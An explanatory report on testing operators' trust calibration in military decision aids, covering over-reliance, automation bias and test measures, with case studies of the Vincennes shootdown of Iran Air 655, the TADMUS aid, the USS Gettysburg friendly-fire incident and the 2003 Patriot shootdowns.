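# How militaries test trust calibration before fielding learned decision aids

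## What calibrated trust is and when militaries test for it

Trust calibration is how closely an operator's trust in a machine, and reliance on it, match the machine's performance in the current conditions. The idea comes from human factors research, which studies how people work with equipment. It matters to armed forces because they increasingly use decision aids, software that classifies, recommends or ranks and leaves a person to accept or reject its output. An aid might identify a radar track as a missile, or a truck as carrying ammunition. The operator's job is to catch the aid's mistakes. An operator who follows a wrong output can kill people on their own side, as American Patriot missile crews did in Iraq in 2003, and one who ignores a correct output may let a real attack through.

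Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, argue that testers have concentrated on the system's technical performance and reliability and neglected how it fits with its operators, although that fit can affect performance. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, also cautions that technical measures may not reflect how well a system performs in operations. Testing the operator and system together requires a different kind of evidence, and the first difficulty is deciding what to measure.

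### Trust and reliance

Much of the vocabulary comes from two papers. In one, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) divided people's dealings with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse means relying on automation too much, and disuse means neglecting it. Abuse occurs when designers or managers automate a function without regard for how this affects the people left operating it.

They traced much disuse to false alarms, which multiply when designers overlook how rare the target is. Suppose one radar contact in a thousand is hostile, and an alarm sounds for every hostile contact and for 2% of harmless ones. A thousand contacts will then set off about 21 alarms, of which one is real. Crews who learn to ignore the alarm have correctly judged that it is usually false, but they will still miss the hostile contact.

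*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the act of following or using the system's output. Lee and See separate the two using a chain from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behavior as far as circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent that last step. An operator may trust an aid but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect reliance, so an overloaded operator may accept the output of an aid they rather doubt.

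Lee and See define calibration as the correspondence between trust and what the automation can do. Trust can be higher or lower than the system's capability warrants. They also describe two finer properties, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how precisely trust follows changes in capability. If an aid goes from excellent to poor and the operator's trust barely changes, resolution is low. Specificity is whether trust is tied to a particular function or moment. For example, an aid might recognize tanks well but trucks badly, and do worse at dusk. An operator with one general opinion of it may be right on average but still trust it too much with trucks and at dusk.

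Miscalibrated trust can affect behavior in two ways. Over-reliance is following the aid when it is wrong. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew followed a faulty navigation system off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring the aid when it is right, as some paper-mill operators did when they refused automated controllers.

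Automation bias, which is narrower than over-reliance, is the tendency to let an aid's output replace one's own search for evidence. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes it as deferring to a system even when contradictory evidence is available. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), connects it to harms ranging from false legal accusations to deaths. The distinction matters in testing because an operator who checks every source, finds nothing wrong and follows an incorrect output has over-relied without automation bias, and more training in vigilance won't help them. To tell the two cases apart, testers need a record of what the operator looked at before deciding.

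### What an acceptance rate hides

The share of the aid's outputs that operators accept is the easiest number to collect in a trial, but it is nearly useless on its own. Suppose an aid makes 200 yes-or-no judgments, 180 right and 20 wrong, and two operators each work through all of them. When an operator rejects a judgment, they enter the opposite answer.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
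| Right judgments accepted | 171 of 180 | 180 of 180 |
| Wrong judgments accepted | 12 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Acceptance rate | 91.5% | 91.5% |
| Final accuracy | 89.5% | 98.5% |

Both operators accept 183 of the aid's judgments. Operator A catches 8 of the aid's errors but discards 9 right answers, and so finishes one answer below the aid's score alone (90%). Operator B catches 17 errors and discards no right answers. In general, an operator's final score is the aid's score plus the errors caught, minus the right answers discarded.

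Operator A shows some skill, rejecting wrong judgments at eight times the rate of right ones (40% against 5%). Someone who accepted 91.5% of the judgments at random would be about 83% accurate. But this aid is right nine times for every time it is wrong, so an operator has to reject wrong judgments at more than nine times the rate of right ones to improve on it. The ratio needed rises with the aid's accuracy. For an aid that is 99% accurate, it must be more than 99.

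An accurate aid also makes few errors for testers to study. One that is right 99% of the time will make about two errors in 200 judgments, too few to estimate over-reliance. Testers therefore insert wrong outputs, called seeded errors, to see whether operators catch them. Even 20 errors is a small sample. Operator B accepted 3 of them, or 15%, but at the usual 95% confidence level the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 36%. Seeding may also teach a crew to distrust the aid if they meet far more errors in the trial than it would make in service.

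Final accuracy is a better summary than acceptance, but it counts all mistakes equally, even though they aren't equal in combat. Dismissing a true warning of an incoming missile and accepting a false one harm different people. A commander can weigh these mistakes if the test report lists over-reliance and under-reliance separately.

### Questionnaires, behavior and interviews

Counting accepted and rejected outputs is one of three common ways to study an operator's trust. In the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), officials list behavioral tests, surveys and interviews with users as the available measures, and concede that some topics still need new survey scales. (The department now also goes by Department of War. Jamison (2026), in *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*, reported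 on a test manual that it released under the newer name.)

Questionnaires ask operators to rate statements about a system, for instance that it works reliably. They are cheap, and they capture the attitude itself. Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems*, recommend giving them before and after use, since questions during a task disrupt it. But questionnaires don't measure behavior. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the studies that had measured both trust in automation and dependence on it, and found that the correlation across people was on average quite low. A crew's high trust score is therefore weak evidence of how much that crew will depend on the system.

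Observed behavior includes acceptances, rejections, and how long the operator took to decide or respond. It is the only one of the three that shows reliance directly, and testers can collect it only while people are using the system. It doesn't record the operator's reason, so an acceptance looks the same in the log whether the operator was convinced or had run out of time. Scoring behavior as over- or under-reliance also requires a known right answer for every case, which testers have in a scripted trial but often lack in a live exercise.

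Interviews can show what operators thought the aid was good at, when they expected it to fail, and why they overrode it at one point and not another. The answers depend on memory and on people's limited insight into their own decisions, and they are hard to compare between crews. Laboratories also record heart rate, skin conductance and eye movements, but researchers must interpret these signals in context before they can infer anything about trust.

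Measuring trust alone is not enough to measure calibration, because calibration is a relation between trust and performance. Liebherr and colleagues describe three methods for measuring it. Researchers can compare how much people trust a good system and a poor one, track whether trust changes as the system's quality changes, or measure how far behavior departs from the ideal. Comparing systems is the most common method because it is the easiest to build into a study, but it doesn't show whether trust in each system matches its performance. If users rate their trust in the good system at 6 out of 7 and in the poor one at 5, they have noticed a difference, but the 5 may still be far too high.

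Whatever the measure, people in a test know they are being tested. *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* (Tate, 2021), written for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that advises the Pentagon, cites the example of software for reading medical images. The software helped physicians find cancers in controlled experiments, but in ordinary clinical practice costs rose, detection did not improve, and in some cases patients did worse. Researchers have attributed the gap to a "laboratory effect", in which people behave differently when they know someone is studying them. Soldiers may likewise double-check an aid because evaluators are watching.

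There is less research on trust than the amount of discussion suggests. In *Trusted Partners*, Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021) found that few American military research programs on autonomy or AI studied trust between people and machines directly. Most pursued technical features meant to "build in" trust, such as explanations of the system's outputs. The Pentagon has since told companies that it needs "a comprehensive way to measure user trust in AI-enabled systems", including over-reliance and under-reliance, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD issues open call to industry seeking new tools*.

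### From development to service

A new American military system normally goes through developmental testing, operational testing, a decision to field it, and then monitoring in service. Each stage gives a different chance to examine the operator.

Developmental testing takes place during design, to find out what a system can do and fix its problems. The program manager, the official in charge of buying the system, is responsible for the testing, which contractors and government test teams carry out. The Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering approves the test strategies of the largest programs under that office's oversight and advises on others (Department of Defense, *DoD Manual 5000.101*, 2024). Engineers at this stage check components, software and compliance with the contract. They can also try early versions with users as part of human-systems integration, the design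 and testing of a system together with the people who operate it. A confusing display is much cheaper to change at this point than later. But the aid is still changing, so users may come to trust a version that is soon replaced.

Operational testing has typical users try a system in realistic conditions to inform the decision to field it. Each military service has an operational test agency, and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a Pentagon official, reviews and approves test plans for programs on an oversight list. This is the natural stage for a calibration test because the participants represent the aid's eventual users, the workload approaches that of real operations, and the aid is close to its final form.

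The fielding decision falls to the milestone decision authority, the official who approves a program's passage from one phase to the next. Tate distinguishes this official's needs from the operator's. The official needs assurance, meaning enough justified confidence to authorize the system's use in specified contexts. The operator needs to rely on the system appropriately, which depends on training, interface and familiarity as well as on test results. Under Tate's definition, a trustworthy system does its job dependably and avoids doing undesirable things, and the people it is meant to work with dependably use it correctly. By that standard, an accurate aid that crews habitually misuse isn't ready, so an official can't judge readiness from accuracy figures alone.

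After fielding, the program manager has to plan for sustainment and set the criteria that will trigger new tests, while the test organizations help monitor incoming data for changes. *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies study for the Department of the Air Force, describes the older sequence used for aircraft. An aircraft that passes operational testing goes to a first unit and reaches "initial operating capability" when that unit can employ it effectively. It reaches full capability sometimes years later, at which point development and testing are complete. The committee concluded that this sequence, with its clean break between developmental and operational testing, was not built for AI and fails when applied to it. Models in service will meet conditions absent from their training data, so they need repeated retraining and retesting.

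### Learned systems and the need for a known level of performance

In a programmed system, people write the rules. An air-defense program might label a track as a missile if it descends faster than a set rate and doesn't answer a radio query. Even if the rule is bad, an instructor can teach it, and an operator who knows it can work out which friendly aircraft the program will mistake for missiles. The Pentagon's guidebook treats such programs as "just software" for testing purposes, even when their makers call them AI.

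A learned system gets its behavior from training on data or experience. Developers show a model many examples and correct its wrong outputs by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until the outputs improve. A model that interprets images may have hundreds of millions of parameters, which generally have no clear meaning in terms of the task. Because nobody wrote the rule the system follows, instructors can't teach it to operators, who have to learn from experience or test results when to doubt the system.

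Test results are harder to summarize for learned systems. Engineers can usually describe a physical system's operating envelope, the range of conditions in which they know it performs acceptably, in a few figures. An aircraft's envelope, for example, is a span of altitudes and speeds and the permissible weather. Behavior inside the envelope changes smoothly, except where engineers can predict from physics that it won't, such as near the speed of sound. According to the guidebook, small changes in a learned system's input can produce sudden large changes in its output, and regions of bad performance can lie scattered through the middle of the range instead of at its edges. In most cases no theory predicts where. The standard statistical practice of testing selected points and assuming smooth behavior between them therefore tends to make a learned system look more predictable than it is.

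Calibration depends on this, because an operator's trust has to be measured against something. Liebherr and colleagues define calibrated trust for a given user, system and scenario, and note that data-driven systems often come with little specification to judge them against. Suppose the aid that got 180 of 200 judgments right made 160 of them in clear air, where it got 155 right (about 97%), and 40 in blowing dust, where it got 25 right (62.5%). An operator who has heard "90% accurate" and relies on the aid equally in both conditions will trust it too little in clear air and far too much in dust. The figure for dust is also uncertain. With only 40 judgments, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 47% to 76%, so the aid could be fairly useful in dust or no better than a coin toss. If testers don't separate out the results for dust, neither they nor the operator will have a figure for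 that condition to calibrate trust against.

The problem is greater with a learned policy, a learned system that chooses actions in sequence. Developers often train one by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. According to the guidebook, the correctness of individual choices becomes clear only at the end of the task, from whether the whole sequence succeeded. A single maneuver in the middle may have no known right answer. If an operator overrules the policy at that point, a tester can't tell from that moment alone whether the operator under-relied on it or saved the aircraft.

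Performance also changes after the test, as field conditions drift away from the training data and developers retrain the model and release new versions. Some of the studies that Liebherr and colleagues review found that people react more strongly when a system's reliability falls than when it rises. A crew that learned to distrust an early version may keep overruling a better one, and a trust score collected on the early version would not show this.

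## The Aegis combat system, from the Vincennes to the Gettysburg

American cruisers and destroyers use Aegis to find, track and shoot down aircraft and missiles. The system is programmed rather than learned. A long-range radar, the SPY-1, feeds computers that keep a numbered file, called a track, on everything the radar detects. The computers share tracks with other ships by data link, label some contacts by preset rules and match weapons to targets. On the cruiser USS Vincennes in 1988, one rule labeled an unknown contact "assumed enemy" if it was flying above 55,000 feet at 1,150 to 2,200 knots.

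Aegis did not identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, stressed this limit in the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The document is better known as the Fogarty report, after the rear admiral who investigated how the Vincennes came to shoot down an Iranian airliner. The crew had to tell airliners from fighters, and only the captain and the tactical action officer could release weapons.

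The crew worked in the combat information center, a room of consoles with four large screens that mapped each contact's position, course and speed but couldn't show its altitude. To get the altitude, an operator had to select the contact ("hook" it) and read a number from a small text display on the console. The display also showed the contact's reply to the ship's Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) equipment, which sends a radio query that an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. Any aircraft can answer in Mode III, but the crew took a Mode II reply to mean that the aircraft was military.

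### Iran Air Flight 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both airliners and fighters. The ship's radar picked it up at 06:47 Greenwich time, 47 nautical miles away. An operator labeled it "unknown, assumed enemy", following a standing order for flights out of Iran. A sailor checked the airline schedule but missed the flight. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the dark room, the time difference between the two cities and the flight's late departure all contributed to that mistake.

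About three minutes after takeoff, the identification supervisor saw a Mode II reply with a code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and announced a possible F-14. The reply probably came from a different aircraft. The IFF equipment picked up replies from a chosen distance, and that distance didn't update as a selected contact moved. The supervisor had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and didn't change the setting for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions that day could have allowed a signal from a military aircraft parked at the airfield to reach the ship.

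Another operator then tagged the contact "F-14" on the large screens. One officer jumped up and called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge him, but the label stayed on the screens. The crew radioed repeated warnings and got no answer. Rogers had permission to fire at 20 miles but held off. Once the aircraft was within 15 miles, the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed air reports to the senior officers, began calling out that it was losing altitude. Rogers turned the firing key 20 to 30 seconds after the first of these calls. Two missiles hit the airliner 8 miles from the ship and killed all 290 people aboard.

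The ship's data tapes and the crew's report to headquarters later that day describe two different flights:

| | Ship's computers, at missile launch | Crew's report that day |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 12,950 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| IFF reply | Mode III only | Mode II and Mode III |

The airliner had climbed steadily from takeoff until the missiles struck. Fogarty judged that if Rogers had relied only on information from the computers, he might not have fired.

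This makes the Vincennes a poor example of over-reliance, though people often cite it as a warning about trusting machines. The system had the correct altitude, and the crew acted against it. Rogers had seated his most trusted air-warfare officer beside him as an adviser, and that officer had the correct altitude on his console but didn't check it. He told the investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people", and people he considered reliable were reporting a descent. Rogers in turn relied on the adviser and didn't normally read the text display himself.

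The crew made the opposite error about the aircraft's identity. The supervisor believed a reading that belonged to another aircraft, although the computers never attached a Mode II reply to the airliner's track. Within seven minutes, the same crew trusted one output too much and ignored another that was correct. A questionnaire on their general trust in Aegis would not have predicted either mistake.

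Fogarty's team could reconstruct this because the tapes recorded most operators' button presses and which contact each had hooked. But the team could not extract the console actions that mattered most, those of the captain, the tactical action officer and the adviser.

### Why the crew reported a descent

After the hearings, Fogarty called in a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who suggested that stress and expectation were the explanation. They thought that once the coordinator was sure the contact was an attacking F-14, he unconsciously distorted the evidence to fit that belief, which the Fogarty report calls "scenario fulfillment". He had reasons to expect an attack, since intelligence had warned of one over the holiday weekend and F-14s had recently moved to Bandar Abbas. The ship was also heeling under full rudder, with books and loose gear falling from the desks. Three other people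 supported his account of a descent, although Crowe noted that they may not have reached that view independently.

The captain of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, noted the aircraft's altitude as 11,000 feet and judged it no threat. But the airliner wasn't flying toward the Sides, so the frigate's crew were under less pressure to decide than the crew of the Vincennes.

Fogarty also allowed for a simpler mistake, in which the coordinator read out the range instead of the altitude, or his listeners confused the two. This is plausible because at a range of 12 miles the airliner was at 12,370 feet, so the range in miles nearly matched the altitude in thousands of feet, and only the range was falling. Such a mistake would explain the reported descent but not the reported speed of 445 knots.

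Another account rests on the track numbers. The Vincennes first labeled the airliner 4474, while the Sides labeled it 4131. The Vincennes's computers identified the two tracks as one aircraft and adopted 4131. About three minutes later, a British warship assigned the free number 4474 to a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away. Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway proposed that the crew asked for an update on 4474 and received data for a Navy aircraft descending to land on a carrier. This reconstruction appears in *Machine Failing*, a 2024 article in the *Texas National Security Review*.

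The tapes offer some support for Dotterway's account. One operator hooked 4474 for five seconds about two minutes before the launch, when that aircraft was flying at 448 knots, close to the speed the crew later reported for the airliner. But he was not the man calling out the descent, and nothing on the tapes shows that he passed the figures on. Fogarty ruled out a track mix-up because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but that doesn't rule out Dotterway's account, which concerns the reuse of 4474.

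Command decisions also removed a check that might have caught the error. Rogers had made his best air-warfare officer an adviser, which left the post of ship's air-warfare coordinator to someone who had qualified only through on-the-job training. In the last two minutes, this officer repeatedly pressed "engage" while his console displayed a prompt to select a weapon, and the missile operator asked for radar guidance more than 20 times before getting it. The adviser was also handling the radio reports to headquarters. Rogers focused on the gunboats, which he considered the more immediate danger.

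Senior officers disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. Crowe thought the true altitude probably would not have settled the question, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet and 9 miles could still attack. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal.

### The software-acquisition explanation

*Machine Failing* looks for causes as far back as the 1970s, when the Navy and its contractor RCA were designing Aegis. Military software has usually followed a "waterfall" sequence, in which developers settle the requirements, then design, build, test and field the system. Operators get to try it near the end, when changing the basic design is slow and expensive. According to the article, this raises the risk of accidents in three ways: crews get confusing displays, developers miss hazards that arise from how crews really use the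 system, and faults that testers find stay unfixed.

Much of the evidence about the display comes from Matt Jaffe, an RCA engineer who had served on warships in the Vietnam War. He wanted the display to show whether a contact was climbing or descending, and how fast. He recalls screaming at his boss when he lost the argument. Operators instead had to compare altitude readings taken at different times, either in their heads or on scratch paper. As Jaffe remembers it, the Navy's review of the written requirements consisted of one meeting that lasted a few hours.

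Evidence from Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), is harder to dismiss as hindsight. They published three weeks after the shootdown but had finished their interviews before it, in March 1988. They found that RCA's test site was on land and could not fire missiles, and that the version of Aegis tested there differed from the one the Navy fielded. In the tests at sea, threats came only from a predictable area, and crews could tell from aircraft leaving the range that a test was about to start. Because the crews knew a target was coming, these tests could show whether they and Aegis could hit it, but not how well they would decide whether an aircraft was a target at all, as the Vincennes's crew had to.

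The acquisition argument explains the final minute less well. A climb-or-descend indicator helps only someone who looks at it, and the adviser did not look at the altitude he already had. The article's other cases don't fully make up for this weakness. Two are accidents, the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain. The only success is the planning software used in the 2021 Kabul airlift. The Air Force developed it in short cycles, but planning flights places different demands on software than air defense does. Still, the argument covers what happens before fielding, while two older theories concentrate on what happens afterward. One holds that accidents are unavoidable in complex, fast-moving systems, and the other that well-run organizations can prevent them. Official inquiries often neglect the period before fielding too; the 153-page Fogarty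 report, for example, never mentions RCA.

The investigation's recommendations did cover displays and testing. Fogarty asked the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens and making the IFF setting follow the hooked contact. He also suggested that some drones in live missile exercises fly like airliners, with matching IFF codes, close to simulated enemies. Testers could then count both the simulated airliners that crews shot at and the simulated attackers they let through. Crist added that battle simulations should measure how stress affects participants.

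### Tactical Decision Making Under Stress

After the shootdown, the Navy set up a research program called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes an experimental decision aid that the program developed for a ship's captain and tactical action officer. In baseline tests with existing displays, experienced officers had made errors much like those on the Vincennes. They confused track numbers, remembered a climbing aircraft as descending, and held on to their first assessment of a threat when new information contradicted it.

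The designers chose not to automate the decision. They tried to present data that ships already had in the form that officers needed. One panel plotted a contact's altitude and range over time, and another laid out preplanned responses and when to make them. A third listed the evidence for and against the aid's assessment of the threat, and the assumptions an officer would have to accept to agree with it. This panel was meant to make people look again at evidence that didn't fit.

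Eight expert teams tried the aid in a simulator. After training and two practice runs, each team went through four crowded, ambiguous peacekeeping scenarios, two with the aid added to their usual displays and two without it, in an order that varied between teams. The researchers logged what the officers attended to, said and did. At set times, the researchers also paused to ask the officers which contacts mattered most, and compared their answers with those of five independent experts.

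With the aid, teams picked out significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through a scenario, but not late, when the threats may have become obvious. They were also significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats. They talked less and, in particular, had less need to clarify a contact's speed, altitude or identity. Officers were attending to the aid in 66% of the one-minute checks and rated its usefulness 5.97 out of 7.

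These results are about performance and use. The experiment varied whether a team had the aid, but not whether the aid's threat assessment was right, so it can't show whether officers would have caught a wrong one. Morrison and colleagues also didn't report how often teams engaged neutral aircraft by mistake, the error that had prompted the program. Instead, they reported that officers rated the evidence panel highly as a way to avoid that error. The study tested eight teams of experts, so it provides little evidence about the less experienced people who also stand watch.

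In 1996 the aid was still a prototype. The researchers had revised it after the experiment and were testing the new version, which had an arrow showing whether a contact was climbing or descending. Crowe had recommended eight years earlier that the Navy look into showing this, but officers using the fleet's conventional displays still had to work it out themselves.

### The USS Gettysburg

In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, the USS Gettysburg, misidentified aircraft, and this time the data was faulty. The ship was protecting the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea while Houthi forces in Yemen launched drones and cruise missiles at the carrier's group. The cruiser fired at two American F/A-18 Super Hornets that were returning to land on the carrier. The first missile destroyed one jet after its two crew members ejected. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind the other.

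The Navy released its investigation a year later. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's IFF equipment had been failing intermittently, sometimes showing old replies and sometimes not showing the encrypted military ones (Mode 5). Link 16, the data link through which friendly aircraft share their positions, had dropped out repeatedly. A radar plane overhead had radar trouble, and the Gettysburg had kept its own radar coverage reduced until shortly before the shooting so that a helicopter could land. The jets appeared on the ship's screens as "unknown", according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025), and the crew took them for anti-ship missiles.

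The watch had changed while the jets were on their way back, and the new operators didn't know that the IFF was down, The Washington Times (2025) reported. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quotes the investigators describing an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and the IFF were working. Some of the crew also believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed.

A safeguard may have made the false belief more dangerous. A commentator in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* says the Gettysburg's missile system queries a target before launch and does not fire if it gets a valid Mode 5 reply. This protects friendly aircraft only while the IFF works. If the IFF fails without warning, a friendly jet looks the same as a missile with no transponder, and a crew who think the safeguard is working may take the lack of a reply as confirmation that the target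 is hostile.

This is closer to over-reliance than the Vincennes crew's altitude error was. The crew's level of trust would have been appropriate for working equipment but was far too high for the faulty equipment they had. Better judgment at the console could not have fixed that alone, because nobody had told the new watch about the fault. The investigators still found that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given the information he had, and "neither responsible nor prudent".

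Testing before the deployment had concentrated on the machinery. The Gettysburg finished a long modernization in February 2023. Liberty Nation's *US Navy Shooting Down Own Fighter Points to Larger Problem* quotes the GAO as reporting that inspectors found several elements of the ship's weapons system inoperable in January 2024. That June the ship launched a missile and hit its target using the updated combat software. The hit was evidence that the system could destroy the target its crew selected, but not that the crew would select the right one, especially with the IFF failing.

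The crew had few chances to practice that with the carrier's aircraft. TWZ reported that the Gettysburg spent only seven of the 45 days before the shooting with the strike group. An official in the group told investigators that their joint sail before deployment had been too short to find out what didn't work and try something else. Exercises could test for this failure by switching off the IFF partway through and timing how long the watch takes to notice.

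A Navy officer told reporters that the software fault behind the Gettysburg's IFF problem affected ships "across the board". The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies and begun 15 training initiatives. *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), U.S. Fleet Forces Command's public summary of the investigation, attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, weak backup among the cruiser's crew and poor cohesion across the group. It does not mention the IFF failure.

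## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the first two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the U.S. Army's Patriot missile system shot down two friendly jets, killing three airmen. The Patriot crews acted on wrong outputs, unlike the Vincennes's crew, who had acted against correct data on their own consoles. The Army had been testing Patriot for about 20 years by then, and its researchers later reviewed the test reports to see how much of the problem testers had already recorded.

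### How Patriot labels a track and fires

A Patriot battery has a radar, up to eight launchers and a van called the engagement control station, where two people run the air battle. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. Patriot's software is programmed rather than learned. It compares each track's flight path and other characteristics with preset criteria and labels the track, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on a radar's signals). One criterion for classifying a track as a hostile missile is that it has not answered an identification friend or foe (IFF) query.

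Patriot fires only after an operator authorizes a launch in semi-automatic mode, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, describe the switch to automatic as trading control to the computer. The switch also limits what testers can observe. In semi-automatic mode, an operator accepts a label by taking an action, which leaves a record. In automatic mode, an operator accepts a label by doing nothing, so testers can't tell whether the operator checked the track and agreed or never noticed it.

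In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, an early American defense against nuclear missiles. Safeguard's designers expected it to operate at the edge of space in a nuclear war, where they could tolerate a high risk of mistakes. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in crowded airspace where tracks are easier to confuse. Its automatic mode also gave the crew few points at which to influence an engagement. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it issued guidance against using the automatic mode.

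In the 1991 Gulf War, engagements with Iraq's Scud missiles moved too fast for people to control each step, so crews switched to automatic mode. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but none were shot down. According to Hawley, the Army became overconfident after the war and began to rely on automatic mode while reducing crews' training and experience.

### The Tornado, the F-16 and the F/A-18

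Shortly before midnight GMT on 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They queried the track by IFF (identification friend or foe), got no reply and fired, killing both men aboard the Tornado.

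*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004) summarizes the British inquiry, which found that several protections had failed together. The Patriot software's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered the many types available worldwide, not just the known Iraqi threat, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's encrypted IFF, Mode 4, had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted IFF that all coalition aircraft also used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery and had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. The procedures for returning aircraft did not account for the Patriot positions.

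The crew over-relied on the label in the sense that they followed it when it was wrong. Automation bias is harder to establish because they looked for other evidence. But their IFF check added little, since the missing reply was already one of the criteria for the label. The inquiry noted that Patriot crews learned "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and that their training had not focused on identifying false alarms.

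The inquiry also estimated that the crew had about a minute to decide, and that the software would probably have relabeled the track if they had waited. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the time at less than 10 seconds. The two figures may measure different intervals, but a crew with a minute can radio the neighboring battery, while a crew with 10 seconds can do little more than accept or reject what the screen shows.

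On 25 March (FlightGlobal's date), an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile site.

By the time of the second shootdown, some Patriot units had begun keeping their launchers on standby while leaving the software in automatic mode, apparently because commanders wanted to review the situation again before any launch. On 2 April, the system displayed a false ballistic missile track, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer missile that switches on its own seeker as it nears the target. According to Hawley's 2017 account, it searched for the ballistic missile but found a Navy F/A-18.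 The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

Hawley's 2007 report had described this incident more simply, as Patriot misclassifying the jet as a ballistic missile. The two versions require different tests, one of whether crews notice that a supposed missile is an aircraft, and the other of whether they notice that a track corresponds to no real object.

According to the later account, the director was trying to keep the decision open and did not mean to accept the false track. He either did not know or had forgotten that his order would set off a launch. The standby procedure was meant as a check on the software, but it created a new way for crews to fire by accident, and they had had less than two weeks to practice the procedure.

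The military's inquiries disagreed about blame. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the interceptor in flight, but Hawley thought the recommendation was unfair and reflected hindsight bias. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that investigators found violations of standard launch procedures. Ricks's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported that U.S. Central Command decided no disciplinary action was warranted.

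### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defense in Iraq "a substantial success". Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and probably stopped every one.

The board identified three shortfalls behind the friendly-fire incidents. Mode 4 IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Air-defense systems such as Patriot and Aegis did not share their tracks reliably, so a battery could be "very much alone". Finally, Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and its operators were "trained to trust the system's software". The board thought this approach suited heavy missile attacks, but the war involved nine ballistic missiles and about 41,000 coalition sorties in 30 days.

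There were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, so even a small error rate would produce more false missile tracks than real ones. If Patriot labeled one friendly sortie in 500 as a missile and identified every real missile, it would classify 99.8% of friendly sorties correctly. But 41,000 sorties would still produce 82 false missile tracks alongside the nine real ones, and only about one missile label in ten would be right. For half the labels to be right, the error rate would have to fall to about one in 4,600.

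The rate of one in 500 is hypothetical, and the board's public summary doesn't give the real one. Counting each sortie once also understates the exposure, because more than one of the roughly 60 American and allied fire units deployed could observe the same aircraft. The board put the number of possible observations in the millions.

An operator who understood these odds couldn't ignore the labels, since one in ten would be on a real missile. The operator would need further evidence, such as another radar's track or the aircraft's planned route. In the example, that evidence would have to be about nine times as likely for a missile as for a mislabeled friendly aircraft to make the odds even.

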